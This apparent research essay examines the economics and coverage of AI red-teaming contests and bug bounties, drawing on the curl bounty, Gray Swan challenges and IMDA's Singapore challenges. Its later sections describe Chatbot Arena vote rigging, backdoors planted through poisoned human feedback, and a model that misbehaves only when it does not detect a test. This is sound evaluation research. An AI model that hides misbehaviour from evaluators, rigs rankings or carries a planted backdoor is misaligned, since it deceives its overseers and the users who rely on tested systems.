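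Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a contest that rewarded short attacks, which they report in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The contest tested published defences in 40 challenges, offered $20,000 in prizes and drew more than 500 participants, who eventually beat every challenge. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. This gave entrants a reason to keep shortening an attack after it succeeded. The researchers argue that penalising length encourages innovation and produces more and better data.

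The penalty for length was mild: cutting a successful attack from 200 tokens to 100 raised its score from 4,800 to 4,900, while solving another challenge could add nearly 5,000. Length therefore mainly affected the ranking of entrants who had solved the same number of challenges. A heavier penalty might have discouraged long attacks, although real attackers have no reason to keep theirs short.

Ranking entrants by their total score keeps the cost fixed and gives those near the top a strong reason to continue, but it offers much less to someone who finds one unusual flaw and stops. It also discourages entrants from sharing ideas, because a rival could use them to move ahead. The organisers of the 2025 challenge combined several of these designs to encourage different strategies and skill levels, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*.

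### What an average prize hides

The 2025 challenge offered $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 entrants made about 62,000 successful attacks, which works out to roughly $86 per entrant and $2.77 per successful attack. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena that Dziemian and colleagues describe offered $40,000. Its 464 entrants made 8,648 successful attacks, or $86 per entrant and $4.63 per successful attack.

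The matching $86 figures are probably a coincidence, since the organisers announced the prizes before they knew how many people would enter. The difference in cost per success may not mean much either, because most Arena scenarios only counted an attack if it stayed hidden from the user, and the total excludes exact duplicates.

In the 2025 challenge, Gray Swan paid 161 people, about 8 percent of the entrants, an average of $1,067 each, and the rest received nothing. Even paying strictly by results would have left the Arena's rewards very unequal. The 50 most active entrants had about 88 percent of the successes, so they would have received about $700 each, and the other 414 about $12 each.

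Bounty earnings are also unequal. By 2024, curl's bug bounty had paid $84,260 to 27 people, an average of $3,120 each. One person had earned $29,620, more than a third of the total. Excluding the five most frequent reporters, the other 22 people averaged about $1,170.

The average prize per person also depends on who counts as an entrant. In a contest that Bozdemir and colleagues describe, 504 people registered but only 217 took part, so counting only participants would more than double the average.

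Cost per success helps an organiser set a budget, but it leaves out staff, computing and most of the contributors' time. If each attempt in the Arena took two minutes, the entrants worked about 9,000 hours for $40,000, or $4.40 an hour. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its classifiers bounty, or about $20 for each estimated hour. Contests with ranked prizes are cheap partly because most of the work is unpaid, so they depend on people having other reasons to take part.

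### Withholding, splitting and selling

A contributor gains by withholding a finding when a later reward is big enough to justify the risk of losing it. If a flaw would earn $5,000 today and $20,000 later, waiting earns more on average when there is more than a 25 percent chance that nobody else will report or fix it first. The product's users remain exposed to the flaw in the meantime.

The code-hosting company GitHub may have created this incentive by accident. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) divided its software bounty into a public programme and an invitation-only one with higher rewards:

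| Severity | Public | Invitation-only |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

To qualify for the private programme, a contributor needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Someone who has found a critical flaw and a high one would earn $15,000 by reporting both through the public programme, but $30,000 by reporting the critical flaw first and waiting to report the other until admitted to the private programme.

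The prospect of higher rewards also gives people a reason to delay reporting what they find. When OpenAI raised its security rewards in November, it applied the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for. It also made up the difference on payments from the previous 30 days, as Pogorelec reports. If contributors expect it to do the same next time, they have less reason to hold findings back.

Splitting means reporting one problem as several. GitHub's public programme pays $6,000 for three medium-severity flaws and $5,000 for one high-severity flaw, so a contributor who could present a high-severity flaw as three medium ones would gain $1,000. Staff can prevent this by paying once for each underlying cause, but that is harder with AI behaviour because often nobody knows the cause. At the Arena's average of $4.63 per success, the entrant with 63 near-identical attacks would have earned $292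 for one idea. Paying once for each of the 21 scenarios in which the idea worked would have reduced this to $97.

Universal-jailbreak bounties create the opposite temptation, to keep a partial success secret until it is complete. Suppose a contributor expects $5,000 for reporting a partial method, but the company would then block the method. With a top reward of $25,000, waiting has the higher expected payout if the chance of completing the method is above 20 percent. With a top reward of $50,000, that threshold falls to 10 percent. Raising only the top reward can therefore delay useful reports. Companies could reduce the problem by publishing fixed amounts for partial results and letting contributors continue with a method after they report it.

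Contributors can also sell their findings to someone else. A company cannot outbid every criminal, but a legal reward may attract people who value their reputation or want to be invited back. Public programmes pay nothing for most jailbreaks, so someone who finds a dangerous one outside a private programme may have to choose between reporting it for free, publishing it and selling it. According to the June 2026 essay, many people already post such findings on Twitter for entertainment. It is hard to know how many people sell them, because neither buyer nor seller has a reason to report the sale.

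### curl with and without rewards

The history of curl's bounty gives some idea of what happens when a project stops paying. The bounty opened in April 2019 and paid researchers more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, more than 15 percent of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5 percent, as people submitted large numbers of false reports written with AI. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the rewards would stop on 31 January.

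Three or four people on the curl team spent at least half an hour each on every report. With 15 percent of reports valid, that came to at least ten hours of work for each real vulnerability, and with 5 percent valid, at least 30. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that bounties give people "too strong incentives" to make up problems.

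Money alone cannot explain the flood of bad reports to curl. HackerOne's figures showed that other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had no meaningful increase in reports over the same year. Rewards may have contributed, but something about curl itself must have too.

After the rewards ended, the number of reports dropped substantially. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, so either change could have caused the drop. On 1 March it returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. By 22 April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16 percent of them were real vulnerabilities. That percentage was three times the 2025 figure, so curl was receiving valid reports at roughly six times the 2025 rate.

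Almost all of these reports involved AI, as many of the bad ones had. When asked what curl had changed to improve the reports, Stenberg said that only the tools had changed. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. Better tools therefore seem a more likely cause of the improvement than the end of the rewards.

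The volume of reports alone soon became a problem. curl refused all vulnerability reports in July to give its maintainers a rest. Stenberg (2026) wrote that the first report arrived within 30 minutes of its reopening in August. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly so that more people can help assess them. By one of its later counts, it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as during the entire bounty program.

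Curl's experience shows that a well-known project can get plenty of valid reports without paying. It doesn't show that pay has no effect, because AI tools made flaws much easier to find at almost the same time as the rewards ended. With rewards, curl might have received more reports, both good and bad. Less famous projects may also find it harder to attract unpaid help.

### AI-written reports

AI changes contributors' incentives because writing a plausible report now takes almost no effort. Suppose a valid report earns $500 and a careless reporter is right 5 percent of the time. Each report earns $25 on average, so the reporter gains by sending as many as possible. A $30 deposit, refunded only for valid reports, would turn this into an average loss of $3.50 per report. Someone who is right half the time would still gain $235 per report on average.

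curl considered charging a fee and decided against it. International payments and disputed charges would have added work, and a fee would have kept out some people with real findings. Reputation scores were not enough either, because someone with a bad record can open a new account.

Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to the bounty platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and that most were false or of low quality. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for the same reason. HackerOne, another bounty platform, however, reported an increase in better AI-assisted submissions. Ross McKerchar, head of information security at the security company Sophos, said that bad reports came from experienced researchers misled by AI agents as well as from beginners, and that some developers had built systems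 that scanned software and submitted reports automatically.

GitHub's new programme is partly a response to this. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that public rewards fell by at least half at every level of severity. Newcomers may submit up to four reports while they establish a record. Someone who is right half the time has a 94 percent chance of at least one valid report in four, compared with 19 percent for someone who is right 5 percent of the time. The limit should filter out many careless reporters without excluding many good ones, unless people get around it with new accounts.

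AI bug reports can identify a real flaw but overstate its importance. In November, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. Human reporters also exaggerate, but a program can send many such reports at once.

### From software flaws to AI behaviour

The economics of submitting reports should apply fairly directly to AI behaviour. If a bounty pays for harmful answers, people can use AI to generate prompts, collect the worst replies and write them up. Checking these reports may be harder than checking reports of software flaws. Someone who reports a software flaw can supply a small program that triggers it, and *High-Quality Chaos* describes most recent reports as very high quality. A transcript of a harmful answer includes no such test of whether the answer is accurate or dangerous,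 though reports of hijacked agents are easier to check.

Fixing a reported flaw in ordinary software usually removes it, but training an AI model on a reported jailbreak only makes that jailbreak less likely to work, and the next model may have different weaknesses. Buying more reports is therefore less certain to use up the supply of flaws in AI models than in software. Paying per report also encourages people to submit many examples of one weakness, which may add little to the developer's training data.

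AI companies have so far responded much as GitHub did, by reserving some of their largest rewards for people they have vetted. This limits the number of reports and the number of people who handle dangerous material. But a contributor's record in software security may be weak evidence of their skill at persuading a language model. The June 2026 essay proposes giving people without a record a test environment where they could show their skill. Public contests already offer something similar.

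## Which people, languages and risks get covered

Rewards influence only the people who take part, and they can report only the flaws they can find and recognise. Coverage is the share of relevant harms, users, languages and settings that testing has reached. Organisers cannot calculate this share exactly, because nobody can list every relevant harm, but they can list the combinations they care about and count the attempts at each.

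The total number of attempts doesn't show how well each language was tested. Suppose an organiser wants to test for ten kinds of harm in 14 languages, and entrants make 7,000 attempts. An even spread would give each of the 140 combinations 50 attempts. If 90 percent of the attempts are in English but they are otherwise spread evenly, each harm gets 630 attempts in English and about five in every other language. If no attempt succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate for each harm, with 95 percent confidence, is about 0.5 percent in English and 45 percent in every other language.

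Public testing can miss a harm because of who takes part, because organisers don't ask participants to look for it, or because members of the public have no way to test for it. These gaps need different remedies. Recruiting more widely won't help if the instructions leave out a harm, and people who can't use the model need access to it, however good the instructions are.

### Who tests

Organisers often know little about their entrants. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 online contest to find innocent-sounding requests that made image generators produce harmful pictures. Of the 214 people who tried it, 88 submitted something. The organisers collected no personal details and estimated where entrants lived from visits to the contest's website. About 57 percent of visits came from North America, 21 percent from Asia, 13 percent from Europe and 7 percent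 from Latin America, with almost none from Africa or Oceania. The mix may have been different among those who submitted. Earlier events at American universities such as Harvard and Carnegie Mellon probably explain some of the imbalance.

Even when a test is open to everyone, it may be unclear who took part. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 exercise that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with NIST, the US standards agency. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. The paper calls the group diverse and multidisciplinary, but gives no breakdown by occupation, age or language.

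Slightly more is known about the people who build tests. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) identifies 107 datasets and code collections for red teaming, 73 of them wholly or partly from universities. All 22 practitioners interviewed for the study had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. This sample may make the field look more academic than it is, because only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to an interview.

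A range of ages is the hardest kind of diversity to recruit. The American exercise admitted only adults, for good reasons, so adults have to play the part of any children who might use the system. In the 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge, for example, a shopping agent was dealing with a user who was supposedly 14. An adult can state a child's age in a prompt more easily than they can imitate the way a child asks for things.

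### The Singapore challenges

Singapore's IMDA instead chose its testers by country and language. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, tested four language models for bias in November 2024. They first held workshops to decide which biases mattered most in their own countries. The Indian experts added caste to the organisers' list, and the South Koreans added physical appearance. The Vietnamese described an age bias against the young, the reverse of the usual Western concern.

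The experts then questioned the models in English and in a language of their own country, behaving like ordinary users instead of attackers. They submitted 2,209 responses as biased. Annotators accepted 408 of the 829 in English (49 percent) and 927 of the 1,380 in other languages (67 percent). IMDA says this suggests that safeguards against bias may be weaker outside English, but warns that the testers' language skills and other factors also affected the result.

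The judges also differed, with IMDA-affiliated staff judging the English responses and an annotator from each country judging those in that country's language. A judge who recognises local insults will accept more submissions, even if the models behave equally badly in both languages. The gap between 49 and 67 percent therefore reflects both the models' behaviour and the judges' ability to notice it.

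IMDA also reports that gender bias made up the largest share of accepted responses, 26 percent, and suggests that developers could use such figures to decide which safeguards to strengthen. Adding the English and regional results together gives a different picture:

| Kind of bias | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 570 | 348 | 61% |
| Region or nationality | 510 | 302 | 59% |
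| Race, religion or ethnicity | 505 | 305 | 60% |
| Social and economic status | 426 | 253 | 59% |
| Biases particular to one country | 198 | 127 | 64% |

Gender had the most accepted responses mainly because people submitted more responses about it. Acceptance rates were nearly equal across categories, and the highest was for country-specific biases, which received the fewest submissions. A developer who set priorities by the number of accepted responses would put the least effort into country-specific biases, even though testers had explored them less than any other category.

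IMDA's second challenge, in January 2026, tested for leaks of confidential data. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes more than 80 participants from 14 countries, nominated by local institutes, with backgrounds in AI, cybersecurity, linguistics and sociology. They had three hours to extract secret strings from seven simulated apps, in English and in versions translated into 12 regional languages. Everyone succeeded at least once in each language, but only six people solved every task. IMDA sorted the attacks into four types and calculated the share of attempts that succeeded:

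| What the attack exploited | English | Regional languages, average |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to recognise intent across languages and phrasings | 48% | 59% |
| The way a model splits text into pieces | 22% | 53% |
| Politeness, authority and social custom | 38% | 26% |
| Requests presented as legitimate tasks | 46% | 47% |

IMDA concludes that the regional versions were more vulnerable to most types of attack. The figures clearly support this for two of the four types. For requests presented as tasks, the difference is one percentage point, and attacks that exploited social custom worked better in English. The regional figures are also averages across countries, so they could hide one language that was much more vulnerable than the rest. Malay counts three times because Brunei, Malaysia and Singapore all tested it.

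The testers' observations suggest why native speakers were worth recruiting. The Singaporeans found that everyday Malay worked better than formal Malay translated from English. The Vietnamese team solved its easy tasks within half an hour, but its Vietnamese prompts did not work as well on apps in other languages. An organiser who only translated English attacks would probably have missed some of these weaknesses.

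### How much a few cases say about a language

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early account of the second challenge, compares one participant's attempts to get a secret from the same app in English and in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. The participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English, but succeeded with the first question in Khmer, which IMDA recorded as taking zero seconds.

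This proves that the app could leak its secret in Khmer, but it is much weaker evidence that apps in general are less safe in Khmer. IMDA's two accounts differ on what the participant did. In the early account, the participant used a logical argument in English and a simple question in Khmer, but in the later report they used the same generic question in both languages. In that report, the Khmer question also failed against one copy of an app and succeeded against another that differed only in its secret string, so someone else asking it might have failed to get the secret. If the participant had already spent an hour on the English version, some of what they learned would have carried over to the Khmer one.

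Selection could also explain the contrast between Khmer and English. If the app leaked equally often in both languages and each attempt were independent, the chance of succeeding on the first attempt in Khmer but needing at least 58 attempts in English would be at most about 0.6 percent. But more than 80 people had seven tasks each, which makes at least 560 pairs of results to choose from. Luck alone could have produced as many as three or four contrasts like this one.

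To test a claim about the language, an organiser would need many people to attempt the same tasks in both languages, with half starting in each. The organiser would need roughly 400 independent attempts per language to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points near a success rate of 50 percent. Five people could make 80 attempts each, but if attempts by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, their 400 attempts are equivalent to only about 81 independent ones. The organiser would therefore need more Khmer speakers as well as more attempts.

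In *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), mixing English with another language made two automatic filters inconsistent more than it made them lenient. The researchers collected requests to image generators from students in Ghana, Nigeria and India, many of whom mixed languages, and ran the filters on the mixed requests and on English translations. One filter passed 39 percent of the mixed requests whose translations it flagged, and the other passed 25 percent. But both also flagged some mixed requests whose translations they passed, so their overall rates were similar. The first filter flagged 4.9 percent of the mixed requests and 5.5 percent of the translations, and the second flagged 20.6 and 20.9 percent. An attacker can still exploit the inconsistency by rewording a request until one version passes.

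### What testers look for

Even a varied group of testers will miss harms that nobody asks them to look for. In the American exercise, Kennedy and colleagues had participants try to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, mistakes from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film guide. An expert in debt collection, for example, would have had little chance to use their expertise.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, 2026) studied how much the wording of red-teaming instructions matters. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. The instructions ranged from asking for any bad behaviour to naming a single risk. Some defined each category of harm, while others let the tester decide what counted as harmful.

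One experiment used the instructions from five exercises with human testers, including Anthropic's 2022 crowdwork and the Agent Red Teaming Challenge. A language model rewrote each set of instructions to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest also named instructions for making a particular poison. The same language model wrote 100 attacks from each set and used them on five models. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged the responses.

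| Instructions | Attack success rate, share of usable attacks |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly / in moderate detail / narrowly | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With / without examples | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With / without definitions of harm | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The partial recovery for narrow instructions came entirely from psychological harm, where the success rate went from 20.7 to 16.0 to 22.7 percent as the instructions became more specific. For the other two harms, more specific instructions succeeded less often. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9 percent of the time, while those that named the poison succeeded 5.3 percent. Feffer and colleagues think naming a severe harm triggered refusals.

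A low success rate for the poison may mean that the model's safeguards work there. An organiser who broadened the instructions to get more successes would learn less about the harm they were worried about. The study also measured only how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm they uncovered.

The findings on examples and definitions are less certain than those on specificity. The researchers varied specificity themselves, but the examples and definitions came with the original instructions. Because there were only five originals, some other difference between them could explain the results. The researchers did not vary instruction length separately either, and short instructions did better than long ones after controlling for the other factors.

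The biggest limit is that the attackers were models, not people. People can ask an organiser to explain a confusing instruction, as entrants did at DEF CON in 2024, and can draw on experiences the instruction doesn't mention. Models may also react to wording that people would ignore. The main patterns held when a stronger model wrote the attacks, so they probably don't depend on one attacker model, but Feffer and colleagues say that simulations cannot replace research with human participants. Their advice to publish the instructions with the results still seems right, because without the instructions a reader cannot tell whether a harm was absent or just outside the task.

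Reporting forms also limit coverage. The students in Ghana, Nigeria and India used a form with a fixed list of harms and an "other" option. Students explained an "other" answer in 21 percent of submissions from Ghana but only 0.3 percent of those from Nigeria. The Nigerian students may have had different guidance on filling in the form, since it seems unlikely that they encountered almost nothing outside the list. The researchers had to leave Nigeria out of their analysis of new kinds of harm.

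### What an open crowd cannot reach

Even with ideal recruitment and instructions, public contests could not safely test for some harms. To test whether a model reveals dangerous biological information, someone has to know whether its answers are right. An organiser can keep the correct answers secret and tell entrants only whether they passed, but a pass still confirms to the entrant that the model's answer is accurate. Companies therefore have good reason to run their biology bounties privately.

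Vetting reduces the danger and can make it possible to test models on dangerous biology, but its effect depends on what the organiser checks. For Anthropic's first classifiers bounty, Sharma and colleagues had a language model score applicants' written answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and invited those with high scores. A dishonest applicant can write a good answer about ethics, and someone skilled at jailbreaking may know little biology. Stricter checks, such as confirming that someone works in a suitable laboratory, would be safer but would limit the testers to a few professions and institutions.

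The main obstacle to testing unreleased models is access, which longer contests would not solve. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge included some unreleased models, so contests can test a model before launch if its developer agrees. The developer chooses which models to enter and when, and may change a model after the test. A company might also use a model internally without ever releasing it. Vetted testers could examine such a model under a confidentiality agreement, but only if the company gives them access.

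Hidden behaviour is harder to find, because a model might act differently when it detects a test. Contests are easy to detect from their invented customers and secret strings. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't detect a test, and it detects 99 percent of contest attempts. Then 10,000 attempts without a failure provide only as much evidence as 100 undetected ones, and the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour in real use rises from 0.03 percent to 3 percent. More entrants would mostly add attempts that the model detects. Records of ordinary use and tools for examining the model's internal workings would help more, but privacy or secrecy concerns would restrict them to vetted people. Behaviour that is rare but not hidden is a simpler problem, because larger contests would help to find it.

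Slow harms such as emotional dependence don't show up in any single conversation. Each reply from a companion chatbot might be kind and reasonable while the user gradually stops seeing friends. An attacker who spends an afternoon trying to make the chatbot misbehave would miss this. To find it, researchers would have to follow ordinary users for months and compare them with similar people who don't use the product. If 2 percent of users became dependent in some measurable way, against 1 percent of the comparison group, a study would need about 2,300 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Each group would be larger than the number of people who took part in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, and its members would have to take part for much longer. Volunteers could still help by reporting their own experiences, which researchers could use to decide what to measure.

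### Attempts to even out coverage

*Going PLACES* is the best-documented attempt to recruit by community. Rastogi and colleagues worked with universities in Kano in Nigeria, Cape Coast in Ghana, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India, choosing cities outside the usual centres. Students learned about AI safety in workshops and discussed how it related to local customs. Over 12 weeks they submitted requests and the harmful images these produced, and local teachers checked their work. Payment to the universities averaged $120 to $150 per person.

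The students submitted 26,139 pairs of requests and images, and only 83 of their requests also appeared in Adversarial Nibbler. Finding some of the failures took local knowledge. Nigerian participants objected to a picture of a cat's eye because of cats' association with witchcraft. When someone in Ghana asked for a surgeon from the Ewe people, a model drew a white man operating on a sheep. Few people outside West Africa would have made that request, though anyone could see that the picture was wrong.

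A smaller share of requests had a cultural reference in the student project than in the open contest (58 percent against 74 percent), but the students' references were more varied. More of them concerned food, places, ritual and law, while the open contest's were heavily weighted towards art. Students in each region used between 25 and 55 languages, compared with 21 in the open contest, but each region also supplied about twice as many different requests, so some increase was likely anyway. One entrant also wrote a large part of the open contest's data.

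The students also received pay, training and weekly feedback that encouraged them to draw on their own lives, so recruitment alone does not explain the results. But the open contest had almost no African entrants, so it probably could not have found the same problems. A gap remains because all the contributors were university students, who may not share the concerns of older people or people who never went to university.

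Organisers can also assign people to test particular languages or harms. IMDA assigned each country its own language, which guaranteed every language some testers, as an open contest cannot. But IMDA acknowledges that its small teams may not have reflected the variety within each country. Testing India in Hindi also leaves out hundreds of millions of people who speak other languages. The benefit of assigning harms is less certain. IMDA did not compare its design with one that let people choose freely, and simulations by Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a narrow target can reduce the number of successes. Fewer successes may be acceptable if the aim is to learn about that target.

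Extra rewards for covering neglected areas have had a limited trial. In its first challenge, IMDA gave five bonus points to testers who found bias in at least four of the five categories. The four broad categories each received between 19 and 26 percent of submissions, while biases particular to one country received only 9 percent. Testers could skip one category and still earn the bonus, and they may have skipped country-specific biases. IMDA also gave five points for every five successes in a single category, which rewarded testers for staying in one category. There was no comparison group, so the effect of the bonuses is unknown.

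The 2026 challenge automatically reduced the reward for each task as more people solved it. This steers people towards unsolved tasks without the organiser having to guess which ones they will neglect. But it works only for tasks already on the list, and the starting rewards were nearly the same, at 450 points for an easy task and 500 for a hard one.

Differences in difficulty can be much larger. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena of late 2025, a success against Claude Opus 4.5 took about 17 times as many attempts as one against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so equal pay per attempt would have required a prize about 17 times as large. When testers may never find a harm, a prize for success may leave them unpaid, however large it is. Organisers could instead pay for a fixed number of varied, logged attempts, so that even unsuccessful searches add to coverage, but someone would have to check that the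 attempts were serious.

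## Contributors who act in bad faith

Organisers who open an evaluation to strangers will sometimes admit adversarial contributors, who want it to come out wrong or want something other than its success. Attacking the model doesn't make someone adversarial in this sense, because contest organisers ask people to do that. An entrant who gets a chatbot to tell a racist joke and reports it accurately has helped the evaluation. A rater who, for fun, marks the same joke as harmless has damaged the results without attacking the model.

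Organisers can rarely observe contributors' intentions, and a wrong label looks the same whether it comes from malice or a mistake. Distinguishing between motives is still useful, because a defence against one may not work against another.

### Spoiling data for amusement

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens when a model learns from both helpful users and "trolls". The researchers, at Meta, took messages that crowdworkers had already labelled as safe or unsafe and divided them among imaginary users, about ten each. They then trained a small model on 200 messages to recognise unsafe language. Its error rate was 4 percent when every user was honest and 31 percent when half were trolls who reversed 80 percent of their labels.

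Removing exactly the trolls' bad data would have brought the error rate down to 8 percent, but in practice no one knows for certain which data is bad. Most of the filters in the study compared each label with the prediction of a model trained on other parts of the data. Discarding single labels that disagreed with the prediction cut the error rate to 19 percent. Discarding everything from users whose labels disagreed too often gave 23 percent, since even trolls labelled some messages correctly. Combining the two methods gave 12 percent.

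A user's record helps because repeated disagreement with the predictions is stronger evidence of bad faith than a single disagreement. Suppose honest users disagree with the predictions 20 percent of the time and trolls disagree 68 percent of the time. Excluding everyone who disagrees with at least six of ten predictions would remove about 81 percent of trolls and less than 1 percent of honest users. But this assumes that honest users disagree at random. Someone with a consistent minority view of what is offensive could look like a troll, so the filter might exclude people whom organisers recruit for their different views.

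All the filters failed against trolls who wrote only subtle unsafe messages and labelled every one as safe. The error rate was 21 percent without a filter, and most filters raised it, in one case to 38 percent. Ju and colleagues suggest that the filters failed partly because there were no correctly labelled examples of such messages.

Crowdworkers reviewed messages that users sent to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the American public. They judged 31 percent of the messages to be poor, and 42 percent of those, or about 13 percent of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. This figure doesn't measure the share of users who are trolls, because some people are rude to a chatbot to see how it reacts, which is roughly what a red teamer does.

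### Pushing a ranking up or down

The best evidence on manipulated rankings comes from Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena that is separate from Gray Swan's contests. A visitor enters a prompt, compares replies from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site then shows the models' names. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B is e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are their scores. A one-point lead means an expected win rate of 73 percent. The site ranks models by general preference, not safety, but developers have a reason to cheat because a high rank is valuable publicity.

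In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that they could usually recognise a chosen model from its replies with more than 95 percent accuracy. In simulations using records of about 1.7 million real votes, it took 3,127 dishonest votes to move the fifth-ranked model to first place, and 381 to move a model near the bottom up four places.

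The bigger obstacle was that any given model rarely appeared, so a manipulator would have had to enter about 206,000 prompts to cast those 3,127 votes. If the site allowed each account 100 prompts a day, this would take 100 accounts three weeks. If the site had no defences, the main expense would be about $440 to build the tool that recognises the model.

Every vote on Chatbot Arena slightly changes the scores of all the models, so a manipulator can promote a favourite model even by voting in matchups that don't include it. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated 20,000 dishonest votes by someone who always recognised both models. The favourite rose by about ten places on average when the manipulator used every matchup, compared with four when the manipulator used only the favourite's own matchups. They report that a few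 hundred votes can be enough for some improvement.

Bad votes are hard to filter out afterwards because a voter who disagrees with others isn't necessarily cheating. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) found that even four conscientious students agreed very little when they rated answers to open-ended questions. They also altered a set of 55,000 votes to see how the ranks of three models would change. All three rose by at least four places when one vote in ten was dishonest, and two of them still moved by five places when one in ten was random. In October 2024, they cast 100 automated votes on the live site, all ties to avoid distorting the ranking, and the site's bot checks did not stop them.

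Huang and colleagues had told the site's operators about the problem in August 2024. The site already had bot detection, usage limits and a check for unusual voting. The operators began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. As of January 2025, they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking. This is only mildly reassuring, since careful manipulation would look like ordinary voting.

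*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) reported further weaknesses, based on about 100,000 of the site's votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 dishonest votes raised some models by as many as 20 places. A manipulator could also raise a favourite by up to 15 places with honest votes, by asking questions only in a language that suited it and always voting for the better reply. A filter for dishonest votes would not detect this. Developers could also gain up to 15 places by entering copies of a model that loses to their own model but beats that model's rivals. Combining the copies with the choice of prompts raised one model by 45 places, though only nine models rose by more than ten.

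The researchers did not try any of this on the live site. They found that the effort required grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes already cast. In their data, fewer than 2,000 added votes moved a model up two or three places, so the same gain might take about 100,000 on the site's main text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes. Newly listed models are easier targets because Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets a minimum of only 1,000 votes. If 100 of the first 1,000 votes were dishonestly cast for a model that really wins half its matchups, it would appear to win 55 percent.

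An attack contest is harder to rig, because judges can check whether an attack worked. An entrant who wants to embarrass a rival's model has to find real failures, which are useful whatever the motive. It is easier to protect a favoured model, by submitting hopeless attempts that lower its measured failure rate. In Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena of late 2025, 8.5 percent of about 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. Another 4,800 hopeless attempts, about the average number made by each of the 50 most active entrants, would have lowered the rate to 6.8 percent. Nothing suggests that anyone did this. Organisers can guard against it by also publishing the share of scenarios in which a model failed, which hopeless attempts cannot reduce.

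### Planting data that misleads later training

Many developers train chatbots on human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to write replies that the second model scores highly. Someone who supplies false comparisons might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.

Experiments differ on how easily poisoned feedback can corrupt a model. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to plant a trigger that would unlock harmful answers, and found training on human feedback "surprisingly robust". They suspect this is because such training already has to tolerate a lot of disagreement among honest raters. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) describes a milder attack, which made a model mention a chosen subject in a chosen tone.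 It needed only a few false examples and succeeded more than 95 percent of the time in many experiments.

According to *GREAT* (2025), earlier studies found that a model could be steered if 1 to 5 percent of its data was false. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a benchmark in which a small increase in that share could have a disproportionately large effect. *GREAT* also studies triggers that are a general kind of message instead of one fixed word, which a search for suspicious words would probably miss. Developers also can't delete all alarming requests, because safety training needs examples of them.

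These experiments show what false data can do once it is in the training set, and Rando and Tramèr assumed no quality checks. One person among millions of chatbot users would struggle to supply 1 percent of the feedback, but a contest has far fewer participants. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the 50 most active entrants supplied an average of about 1.8 percent of the successful attacks each. They had less control than a rater would, because they wrote the attacks but the judges decided which ones had worked. Developers who also let contributors label the results should limit how much of the training data comes from any one person.

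### Practising and collecting attacks

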